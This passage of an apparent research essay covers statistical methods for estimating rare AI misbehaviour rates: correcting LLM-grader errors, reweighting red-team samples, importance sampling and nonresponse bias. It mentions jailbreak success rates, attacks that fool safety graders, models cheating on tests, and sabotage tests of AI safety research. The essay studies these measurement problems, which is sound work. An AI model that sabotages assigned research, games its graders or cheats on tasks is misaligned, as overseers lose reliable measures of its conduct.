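| PPI | 3,140 | 67 |
| Human labels only | 1,520 | 323 |
| PPI++ | 1,100 | 65 |

The same grader reduces the labelling needed by four-fifths for a common behaviour, but for a rare one it saves only about a quarter, and only with PPI++. Under Arawjo's rule of thumb, a grader is worth using if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At a true rate of 1%, this grader's squared correlation is 0.27, which falls between the two thresholds. The figures for rare behaviour are also optimistic, because 1,100 random responses would include only about 11 bad ones, too few for the usual normal approximation to be reliable.

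The ranking changes if the labelled cases are not a random sample. Evaluators often include many harmful responses in the labelled set to study how the grader fails. If half the labelled responses are bad, the grader flags 46% of the set and people flag 50%, so PPI adds four points to the observed 2.88%, giving an estimate of 6.88%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 1%, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) directly compared Rogan-Gladen with its own method, which calibrates the grader's scores. When the true rate differed between the labelled set and the test set, Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the paper's method was off by up to 14 points. The paper's method was otherwise much more efficient.

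### Do the corrected intervals contain the truth?

Most of the tests on real data use Chatbot Arena, where human votes supply the true answer. Lee and colleagues estimated win rates for six models with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, using 10% of the votes to measure its errors. Over 100 random splits, the 95% Rogan-Gladen intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. They also tested seven graders, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier benchmark for graders.

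Chen and colleagues compared the methods on three pairs of models with two graders, aiming for 90% coverage. Intervals from raw grader scores contained the true win rate anywhere from 0% of the time to nearly always, depending on whether the grader's errors canceled out. PPI++ came close to 90% coverage, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan-Gladen reached 100%, but its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they barely narrowed down the win rate. Each split had only 41 to 49 human labels, and the usual formula gives an interval about 25 points wide from those labels alone. The graders therefore seem to have added little, which fits what Lee and colleagues found.

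*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used PPI to rank models on three capability benchmarks with 5% of the answers labelled. Coverage was between 89% and 95%.

None of this work tests a behaviour as rare as 1%. The simulations by Chen and colleagues covered true rates from 10% to 90%, and the win rates in their real data were mostly near one half. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on safety data, but it tests only whether the failure rate is below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 2%. With the grader above, a true rate of exactly 2% would produce an observed rate of 3.76%. If the evaluator has checked the grader on 1,000 acceptable and 50 bad responses, the method lowers the cut-off from 3.76% to about 3.0% to allow for uncertainty, and the model with an observed rate of 2.88% passes.

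Feng and colleagues tested their method on two datasets of toxic comments and one of model responses labelled for safety. It kept the chance of passing a model that should fail at about the intended 5%, but PPI was usually better at passing models that deserved to pass. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, which is when a safety evaluator would most want to use them.

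### Graders make different mistakes on different responses

Both corrections work only if the labelled responses resemble the rest in whatever affects the grader's mistakes, which can be something superficial. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 graders pairs of responses to safety-related prompts and asked which was safer. In one test the two responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. Most graders favoured the apologetic copy, one by a net 98%.

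In a more realistic test, the pairs came from different models. Adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and changing which response came first changed it by up to 30. Command R penalised apologies rather than favouring them. Graders that agreed more with people were not reliably harder to fool. All 11 graders are models from 2023 or 2024, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that strong graders, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several.

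These tests compare pairs, so their results don't translate directly into sensitivity. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring it in *Know Thy Judge*, where changing only the style of responses raised safety graders' false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose a model misbehaves 30% of the time, and its style lowers the grader's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.66. An evaluator who still corrects with 0.90 will report a rate of 21.8%.

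Attacks change the grader's error rates too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five attacks, and found that graders' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the topic. The title's "coin flip" overstates how unreliable graders are in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that one grader had already flagged, and the main comparison balanced harmful and harmless cases, so the easy refusals were missing.

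If a grader sometimes flags harmless responses, repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. An attack called Best-of-N tries many variations of a prompt and keeps the response that a grader rates most harmful. If every response is harmless and the grader's specificity is 0.98, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent attempts is 87%. Schwinn and colleagues correct attack success rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses the grader missed.

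A majority vote of three independent graders like the one above would have a sensitivity of 0.972 and a specificity of 0.9988, and would report a true rate of 1% as 1.09%. But real graders are not independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even across providers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got their best results from a panel of three graders chosen partly for their opposing biases. The panel was much less sensitive to superficial features than most single graders, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected it. A panel therefore needs to be validated against human labels, as a single grader does, especially since the choice of grader was the largest source of variance in AILuminate.

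### One correction for two models

A grader's error rates can differ between models, so measuring them once and reusing them for every model can bias comparisons. Suppose models A and B both misbehave 1% of the time and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 on both, but B writes more bluntly and the grader's specificity is 0.98 on A and 0.97 on B. The observed rates are 2.88% for A and 3.87% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 1% for A and 2.1% for B, so B appears to misbehave about twice as often. Adding more machine labels would narrow the confidence intervals without removing this false difference.

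Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores put it about 12 points behind because both graders were much worse at judging its answers. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same grader error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points with one grader and 22 with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

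The remedy is to draw a separate random validation sample for each model from the responses the evaluator is scoring. If the report gives separate rates for each attack or language, each attack or language needs its own sample. *Judging the Judges* (2026) supports checking each model separately, since it found that graders' length bias varied by model family and that a fix tuned to one provider may not transfer to another. At 1,100 labels per model, comparing ten models on a behaviour with a 1% rate takes 11,000 labels.

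Using a separate sample for each model doesn't make the comparison reliable when the grader is very poor. In Fiedler's biology case, separate Rogan-Gladen corrections gave intervals more than 95 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of the true 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting any comparison. These figures can reveal a problem, but they can't establish that sharing a correction between models is safe. On the maths questions, where the two models were practically tied, the differences in J were compatible with zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

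Simulating random mistakes is a much weaker check. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, flipped its grader's labels at random 1,000 times and found that the rankings of models barely changed. This does not rule out systematic bias, as the paper acknowledges, so the grader could still be harsher on one model than another.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that may suit an evaluator who has only a few human labels per model. It estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that the human labels support. The method accepts a little bias in return for less variance. A second version lets the error rates differ between responses graded with high and low confidence. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best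 alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

### When the human labellers disagree

All these methods treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that labellers agree or that a set procedure settles their disagreements. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time and the labellers wrongly flag 1% of its acceptable responses, they will report a rate of about 2%, and both corrections will also give about 2%. A corrected rate estimates the share of responses that these labellers, following these instructions, would have flagged if they had read them all.

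The instructions given to labellers strongly affect the measured rate of harmful responses. Schwinn and colleagues told labellers to judge whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code that would never run could count as harmful. A team interested in real-world damage would have labelled it harmless and reported a lower rate from the same responses. Schwinn and colleagues also checked 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with them on harmful or harmless 95% of the time. That is good agreement for responses a grader has already flagged, but if people disagreed on 5% of all responses, the disagreement would be five times the rate in the 1% example.

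In practice, the evaluator can include the labelling procedure in the definition of the target quantity, for example "the share of responses that at least two of three trained reviewers label unsafe under this rubric". The evaluator can also publish the rate when one reviewer's unsafe label is enough and the rate when all three must agree. If a model is under the safety limit on one definition and over it on another, collecting more labels will not settle whether it meets the limit.

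Reviewers should also work without seeing the grader's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed it to them. By the paper's own account, this pulls people towards agreeing with the grader and would make the grader look more accurate than it is.

For subjective tasks such as safety, Feng and colleagues suggest a more ambitious approach that treats the truth as not directly observed and models the human labels as noisy too. They leave this to future work. Such a model would need an assumption about how the labellers' mistakes are related. If the same polite wording fools both people and graders, their agreement on wrong labels will look like accuracy.

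## Reweighting unrepresentative prompts and red-team samples

Even with a perfect grader, an evaluation will give the wrong failure rate for deployment if its prompts were chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Red-team samples and many safety benchmarks are built this way. When a poll contains too many pensioners, the pollster gives each of them less weight. Evaluators can do the same with adversarial prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, but only if they know how common such prompts are in real use.

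### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

A red team succeeds when it finds a serious failure that the developer can fix. For that purpose, it makes sense to spend the whole budget on prompts that look dangerous, because a random sample of customers' conversations would contain very few of them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests as crucial for rare risks, although the prompts come from a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". Replayed ordinary traffic predicted how failure rates would change after a release better than prompts that had caused earlier failures did.

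Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming shifts towards whatever prompts succeed. It shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable those prompts were before the search, which is needed to estimate a failure rate.

Outsiders often cannot reconstruct the selection either. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports that common jailbreak datasets hold only 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers cut them further, to as few as 40, often without documenting how they chose the prompts. Without that documentation, nobody can calculate weights for the sample.

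### Post-stratification and inverse-probability weighting

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 1,000 adversarial prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones. The model fails on 100 of the adversarial prompts (10%) and 1 of the ordinary ones (0.1%), so the raw failure rate is 101 in 2,000, or 5.05%. But only 1% of prompts in deployment are adversarial.

Post-stratification corrects the raw rate in four steps. The evaluator divides the prompts into groups, called strata, that are also recognisable in deployment traffic, and calculates the failure rate in each. The next step is to find out what share of deployment traffic each stratum makes up. Finally, the evaluator multiplies each failure rate by its stratum's deployment share and adds the results:

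reweighted rate = (0.99 × 0.1%) + (0.01 × 10%) = 0.199%

The corrected rate is about 0.2%, roughly one twenty-fifth of the raw one.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer by weighting each sampled case by one over its chance of selection. Suppose the company has a log of a million conversations, 10,000 of them adversarial, and draws 1,000 of each kind at random. Each adversarial conversation had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so it stands for 10 in the log, while each ordinary one had a 1 in 990 chance and stands for 990. The 100 adversarial failures therefore represent 1,000 failures and the single ordinary failure represents 990, which makes 1,990 per million, or 0.199% again. This method is more convenient when the chance of selection varies from one conversation to the next, for example when a filter picks riskier-looking conversations more often.

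Analysts who don't know the probabilities have to estimate them. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (2023) describes how the organisers of a large COVID-19 survey on Facebook did this by modelling each user's chance of responding from age and gender. Weights based on these estimates remove the bias only if respondents resemble nonrespondents of the same age and gender.

Handwritten red-team prompts have no selection probability because nobody drew them from traffic. An evaluator can still post-stratify them, but only under the strong assumption that the red team's adversarial prompts cause failures as often as customers' adversarial prompts do. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs. Seven jailbreaks circulating online appeared repeatedly, with success rates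 from 16% to 71%. The average, weighted by how often people used each one, was 52%. A tester who had tried only the best known, "Do Anything Now", would have estimated 16%.

### The effective sample size

Reweighting has a price in precision, because some of the prompts now count for very little. The statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted cases would be as informative:

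effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, each weight is the stratum's deployment share divided by its share of the test, which gives 1.98 for an ordinary prompt and 0.02 for an adversarial one. The formula then gives an effective sample size of 2,000² / 3,920.8, or about 1,020. For estimating something unrelated to whether a prompt is adversarial, the 2,000 weighted prompts are therefore only about as informative as 1,020 equally weighted ones.

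Kish's figure is too pessimistic for failures because they are strongly related to the weights. The adversarial stratum produces half of all deployment failures, and a thousand prompts are enough to estimate its failure rate well. The reweighted rate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, about the same as 2,000 prompts drawn at random from deployment would give.

That is still imprecise for a rate of 0.2%. The other half of the estimate comes from a single failure on an ordinary prompt. A 95% interval for one failure in 1,000 is 0.003% to 0.56%, so even if the adversarial rate were known exactly, the deployment rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.65%. Another thousand adversarial prompts would barely narrow that range.

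Kish's figure also measures only the precision lost to uneven weights. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that the figure does not account for any selection bias that remains after weighting.

### Oversampling risky cases on purpose

Importance sampling uses the same weights, but the evaluator chooses the selection probabilities before testing. If P is the probability of a case in deployment and Q is its probability in the test, then:

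estimated rate = average of (1 if the case fails, 0 if not) × P/Q

The estimate is unbiased as long as Q is above zero wherever failures can happen.

Oversampling adversarial prompts to some extent gives a smaller standard error than either a random sample or an even split. Under a rule that Neyman published in 1934, the best number of cases from each stratum is proportional to its deployment share multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within it. In the running example, that means about 175 adversarial prompts and 1,825 ordinary ones. The standard error falls to 0.077 points, and a random sample would need about 3,400 prompts to match it. The evaluator needs rough estimates of the two failure rates beforehand, which a pilot can supply.

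Too much oversampling of adversarial prompts makes the estimate erratic, even though it is still right on average. With 1,990 adversarial prompts and 10 ordinary ones, 99 evaluations in 100 would have no failures on ordinary prompts and give an estimate of about 0.1%, half the true rate. The other would have one such failure and give an estimate of about 10%.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to maths problems with slots for names and numbers. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about 10 million ordinary runs. But failures clustered. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. Over several rounds, the method identifies the values that cause failures and samples them more often, while still drawing some samples from the original distribution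 so that no weight becomes extreme. This cut the number of runs needed by a factor of between 4 and 156. The paper leaves out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study, so the method is untested where failures are that rare. Arithmetic errors may also cluster more neatly than misbehaviour does.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to safety by oversampling responses, whereas Kim and colleagues oversampled prompts. They took 313 harmful requests and altered each model's internal activity to make a less safe copy. They sampled answers from the copy and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. If the copy is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one two-thousandth of a failure.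 The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely response, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 ordinary samples. With so many samples, false alarms by the grader could account for some of the 74%, but probably not most of it, because the same grader found that another model, Olmo-3-7B, gave a harmful answer to only 18% of requests.

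Grader errors limit how accurately importance sampling can measure very rare behaviour. The method can estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers, including false alarms. With the specificity of 0.98 used in the earlier examples, the grader would wrongly flag about 2% of answers, which is 200 times the true rate.

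The method also estimates the rate of harmful answers for only one request at a time, and small changes in wording affect that rate enormously. When another model reworded a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes 25 times, the worst version raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The evaluator therefore still has to know which wordings people use and how often.

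Making an unsafe copy requires access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators lack. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no copy. It samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts the sampling budget towards partial responses that look likely to end in failure.

RareTrap, a method developed by Eshra and colleagues, requires only the ability to send prompts and read answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe outcomes, generates variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and after three rounds 40% of the prompts cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04%. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude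 Sonnet 4.6, produced excessively long output. But a formula generates the prompts from another model's vocabulary, so they are not requests people would type. The estimates also varied substantially depending on which model supplied the vocabulary. The researchers present the estimates as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as deployment rates.

### Forecasting failures beyond the sample

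Engineers use extreme-value theory to extrapolate from a few decades of records to the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measured the elicitation probability, p, the chance that one response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a p of 0.001 can look safe after a few tries.

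They converted each p into a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten queries with the highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises among the highest scores. Extending that line to a share of 1 in 100,000 predicts how dangerous the worst of 100,000 queries will be.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all their settings. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The forecasts also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off.

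Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses the many other ways of giving the same information. The line is fitted to only ten points, so it also depends heavily on which queries were sampled. The larger restriction is that the test queries must come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. The method extrapolates from few queries to many, so an evaluator who starts with unrepresentative queries will forecast the worst case for the wrong distribution.

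Angell and colleagues used their own estimates in a similar forecast, which predicted the worst case among unseen queries well. However, they had randomly split a set of queries made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so nearly all the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests the method had already been given.

### Large samples that nobody drew at random

Developers often have a very large sample of real conversations, such as those from users who agreed to share their data. Its size is little protection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is exactly the product of three terms:

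sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between having the outcome and being in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, but nothing does when users decide whether to share.

Suppose a developer has 1 million of 100 million conversations, so f is 0.01, and ρ is 0.005. If a model flatters the user in half of all conversations, the sample will be wrong by 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. The usual margin of error would be 0.1 points. The number of random conversations that would give the same typical error is approximately:

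bias-adjusted effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

For the million conversations, the effective sample size is about 400. The correlation is realistic, since Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large 2016 US election survey. They were probably slightly less willing to report their choice. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeated the calculation for 2024 and found that bias cut the effective sample by more than 99% in the biggest states. In the PRISM experiment by Kawano and colleagues, a correlation of 0.03 with 5% of the responses sampled gives an effective size of about 58.

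A correlation of 0.005 implies stronger selection when the behaviour is rare than when it is common. In the flattery example, it arises if flattering conversations are about 10% more likely than others to enter the sample. For a failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations, the failures would have to be more than twice as likely as other conversations to enter, and the sample would show a failure rate of 0.26%. A correlation of −0.005 is impossible at that rate, because a sample that missed every failure would have a correlation of only −0.003. Meng derives these limits, and an evaluator who borrows a value of ρ from election polls should check it against them.

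An evaluator cannot estimate ρ from the sample alone, because it contains nobody who stayed out. Without an anchor, the evaluator can only try a range of plausible values for ρ and report how much the estimated rate changes.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official vaccination records. In May 2021, the Facebook survey, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of adults with at least one COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses per round overestimated it by 14 points. An Ipsos poll for the news site Axios, with about 1,000 responses per round, was off by about 4 points, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. By the formula above, the Facebook survey's effective sample size in April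 was below 10.

All three surveys used weights. Facebook weighted by age and gender but not education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The missing education weights were only part of the problem, since the Census Bureau weighted by both education and race and was still off by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Ipsos poll using only Facebook's variables. Ipsos's overestimate rose from 1 point to 2, while Facebook's was 11. Ipsos had recruited people by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to those without internet access. This recruitment seems to have mattered more than the weights.

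The errors also grew over the spring, so the two big surveys exaggerated the trend as well as the level. An evaluator comparing this year's model with last year's therefore can't assume that the bias in a set of shared conversations will cancel out.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of this work, objects that no single number sums up a survey's value for every purpose. It estimates that the Facebook survey's effective sample size is in the thousands or tens of thousands for deciding which areas need resources. The evidence for this is mixed. The survey's ranking of states by vaccine uptake agreed poorly with official figures in March 2021 (rank correlation 0.31) but much better in May (0.78). Similarly, a biased collection of conversations might show which topics cause the most failures even if its overall failure rate is useless.

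### What weights cannot fix

A weight multiplies cases in the sample, so it cannot correct for a stratum with no cases. Beyer and colleagues note that jailbreak datasets consist mostly of short, single-turn prompts in English. Suppose 2% of a model's traffic consists of week-long tasks that the evaluator never tested, and the model fails on 0.2% of the rest. The overall failure rate could be from 0.2% to 2.2%. The evaluator could get a single figure by assuming that the model fails on long tasks as often as on short ones, but the sample contains no evidence for that assumption.

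Deployment shares can be nearly as uncertain. In WildChat, two automatic classifiers disagreed about which user messages were toxic. Both flagged the same 3.73% of messages, and at least one flagged 10.46%. Toxic messages are not necessarily adversarial, and most of the flagged ones were sexual, but the gap shows how much a share can depend on its definition. Using these two shares in the running example gives deployment failure rates of 0.47% and 1.14% from the same test results. The share also varies with the traffic measured. A single classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, and neither is likely to match a company's private traffic.

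A classifier's false alarms raise the measured share of adversarial prompts, just as a grader's false alarms raise the measured failure rate. If the classifier had the same error rates as the grader in the earlier example, the measured adversarial share would be 2.88% when the true share is 1%, and the reweighted failure rate would be 0.39% instead of 0.2%. An evaluator should correct the share for these errors before using it as a weight.

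Attackers who adapt are a harder problem, because their behaviour depends on the model. People who find a jailbreak that works will reuse it and pass it on, so the share of traffic in the most dangerous stratum rises after release. There is a hint of this in WildChat, where the two least successful of the seven jailbreaks had fewer than 5 uses per person and the others had between 6 and 18. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. For attackers who do, a worst-case target is more useful than an average over past attempts.

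### When the test finds no failures

An evaluation with no failures still doesn't show a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

95% upper limit on the rate = 3/n

With 1,000 clean conversations, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Beyer and colleagues recommend for jailbreak tests, gives a slightly higher limit of about 3.7/n, or 0.37% here, because it splits the 5% between both ends of the interval.

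Williams and colleagues set about 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low takes 100,000 conversations without a failure, and even that result is compatible with up to 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. To compare rates when a category has no failures, they add half a failure to the count and one conversation to the total, which avoids dividing by zero. For 100,000 conversations without a failure, this gives a rate of 0.0005%, which is too low to use as a ceiling because it is one-sixth of the 0.003% upper limit.

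The rule assumes that conversations are drawn independently and at random from deployment, and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, the limit for 1,000 conversations rises to 0.33%. The limit also changes if half the test prompts are adversarial, as in the running example. If all 2,000 results are clean, dividing 3 by 2,000 gives a limit of 0.15%, which is too low. Only the 1,000 ordinary prompts provide much evidence about ordinary traffic, which makes up 99% of deployment, so the limit is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by Kish's effective sample size of 1,020 also gives about 0.3%.

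A red team that makes 1,000 attempts without success can use the formula too, but the limit applies only to further attempts of the same kind by the same team, not to attempts by ordinary users or by a team with better attacks.

### Estimating how many failures remain undiscovered

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. Two red teams could try the same with the distinct failures they find:

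estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

If two red teams find 40 and 50 failures, with 20 in common, capture-recapture estimates that there are 100 in total. Together the teams have found 70, so an estimated 30 remain. None of the language-model studies described above uses this method, and its use for red teaming rests on the analogy with ecology.

The analogy fails when the teams share methods. The formula assumes that team B is no more likely to find the failures team A found than the ones team A missed. Suppose a model has 200 distinct failures, and role-play easily exposes only 100 of them. Both teams rely on role-play, and each independently finds half of the easy failures and 5% of the others. Each team finds 55 failures, with about 25 in common, so the formula estimates a total of about 120. The teams would conclude that about 35 failures remain undiscovered,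 when the true number is about 115.

If team B specialises in the other hundred failures instead, each team still finds 55, but only about 5 overlap, and the estimate rises to 605. The estimate for the same set of failures can therefore be 120 or 605, depending on how similar the teams' specialities are. Red-teamers read the same papers and use the same tools, so an underestimate is more likely. With similar teams, the result is best treated as a minimum.

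Counting the overlap is also harder than counting tags. If both teams used a fictional story to obtain different dangerous instructions, they found one failure or two depending on how "the same failure" is defined. A broad definition increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so the teams should agree on the definition before they compare lists.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a more modest calculation that needs only one team. The chance that the team's next successful attack will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of successes. If 60 of 400 successful attacks were the only ones of their type, the next success has about a 15% chance of being a new type. This estimate helps a developer decide whether to continue the same search, but it does not cover failures that the team's methods could never find.

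## Accounting for refusals, discarded runs and unpublished results

Even a well-chosen set of prompts will not produce a usable result from every run. Models refuse tasks, software crashes, evaluators throw out runs they distrust, and developers keep some scores to themselves. Survey researchers call missing answers nonresponse, and the error they cause is:

nonresponse bias = share missing × (rate among observed cases − rate among missing cases)

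Suppose 15% of an evaluation's runs are missing and the model misbehaved in 10% of the rest. If it would have misbehaved in 30% of the missing runs, the bias is 0.15 × (10 − 30), or −3 percentage points, and the true rate is 13%.

### Why a low response rate does not prove bias

The response rate limits how large the bias in a poll can be, but the actual size also depends on how much the people who don't answer differ from those who do. If 90% of people answer and the other 10% differ from them by 40 points, the poll is off by four points. A poll can be unbiased even with a 10% response rate, if the people who answer think like everyone else.

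*The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) gathered 59 studies designed to measure nonresponse bias. According to *Against All Odds*, a paper on survey methods, this review and an earlier one found that the nonresponse rate was a poor guide to the average bias. But Cornesse and Bosnjak's 2018 review of 69 papers found less bias where response rates were higher.

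Even when the completion rate is high, missing runs can badly bias the estimate of a rare behaviour. If 97% of runs finish and the model misbehaves in 1% of those, the missing 3% could contain about three-quarters of all the misbehaviour.

### The voters who stopped answering in 2012

In mid-September 2012, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points in the US presidential polls. After their first debate on October 3, Romney led in nine of the next twelve polls, and commentators concluded that Obama had lost voters. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) argues that most of the swing came from a change in who answered the polls.

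Obama's support fell from 51% to 46% between two Pew Research Center surveys, one before the debate and one after. The share of respondents who said they had voted for him in 2008 also fell five points, from 47% to 42%. Either the debate had changed people's memories of their own votes, or the second survey had reached fewer Obama voters. Pew had questioned different people each time, so its data could not show which had happened.

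To separate the two explanations, the researchers used a panel of Xbox owners who could answer a short survey every day. More than 83,000 of them had answered at least once before the debate and had stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they joined. The panel was 93% male and very young, so the researchers weighted it to resemble the electorate. When they weighted by age, sex, race, education and state, Obama's support fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much as it had in the published polls. When they also weighted by party, ideology and past vote, it fell by only two to three points. Democrats had become less willing to take the survey, even compared with Republicans of the same age, sex and education.

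Only 0.5% of the panel switched from Obama to Romney around the debate, and 0.2% switched the other way. RAND, a research institute, paid members of a separate panel two dollars per interview and got answers from about 80% of them, compared with under 10% for a typical Pew poll. Obama's share of the two-party vote never fell below 51% in RAND's data but fell from 55% to 48% in Pew's. The RAND data support the explanation without relying on the Xbox weights.

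*Mark Palko, Doug Rivers, and Nate Silver scooped us!* (2022) recounts that the blogger Mark Palko had described this mechanism, called differential nonresponse, in 2012. When a candidate is rising, their supporters are happier and more likely to respond to a poll, while supporters of a falling candidate are less likely to. Differential nonresponse is especially misleading about trends because the group missing from the poll changes with the news.

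Something similar can happen between versions of an AI model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report accompanying the model's release) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute of whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. Opus 4.6 refused safety research tasks in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. A model can't sabotage a task it refuses outright, so in 1,000 interactions Opus 4.6 would have about 740 chances to sabotage and Opus 4.5 about 400. If sabotage per interaction rose from one version to the next, the model might have become less trustworthy, or it might only have refused fewer tasks.

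### What goes missing from an AI evaluation

The table lists the main gaps and the direction in which each is likely to bias a result. These are plausible defaults, and a particular evaluation can differ.

| Missing result | Why its absence may be related to the outcome | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a capability test, scored as a failure | The model may be able to do the task | Ability looks too low |
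| Crashed run | Long runs and destructive actions cause more crashes | Misbehaviour looks too rare |
| Run discarded for cheating | Cheating is misbehaviour, and is more tempting on tasks the model can't solve | Misbehaviour looks too rare, ability too high |
| Transcript deleted because the model mentioned a test | Unrealistic or broken scenarios prompt such remarks | Either direction |
| Conversation of a user who opted out of data sharing | People may withhold their most sensitive conversations | Misbehaviour probably looks too rare |
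| Result the developer did not publish | Developers have less reason to publish bad results | Model looks too good |

A refusal is a valid result in a test of how a model responds to harmful requests, but in a test of whether the model could help build a weapon, it leaves that ability unmeasured. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples were compromised by refusals, which tells readers what share of the results is missing.

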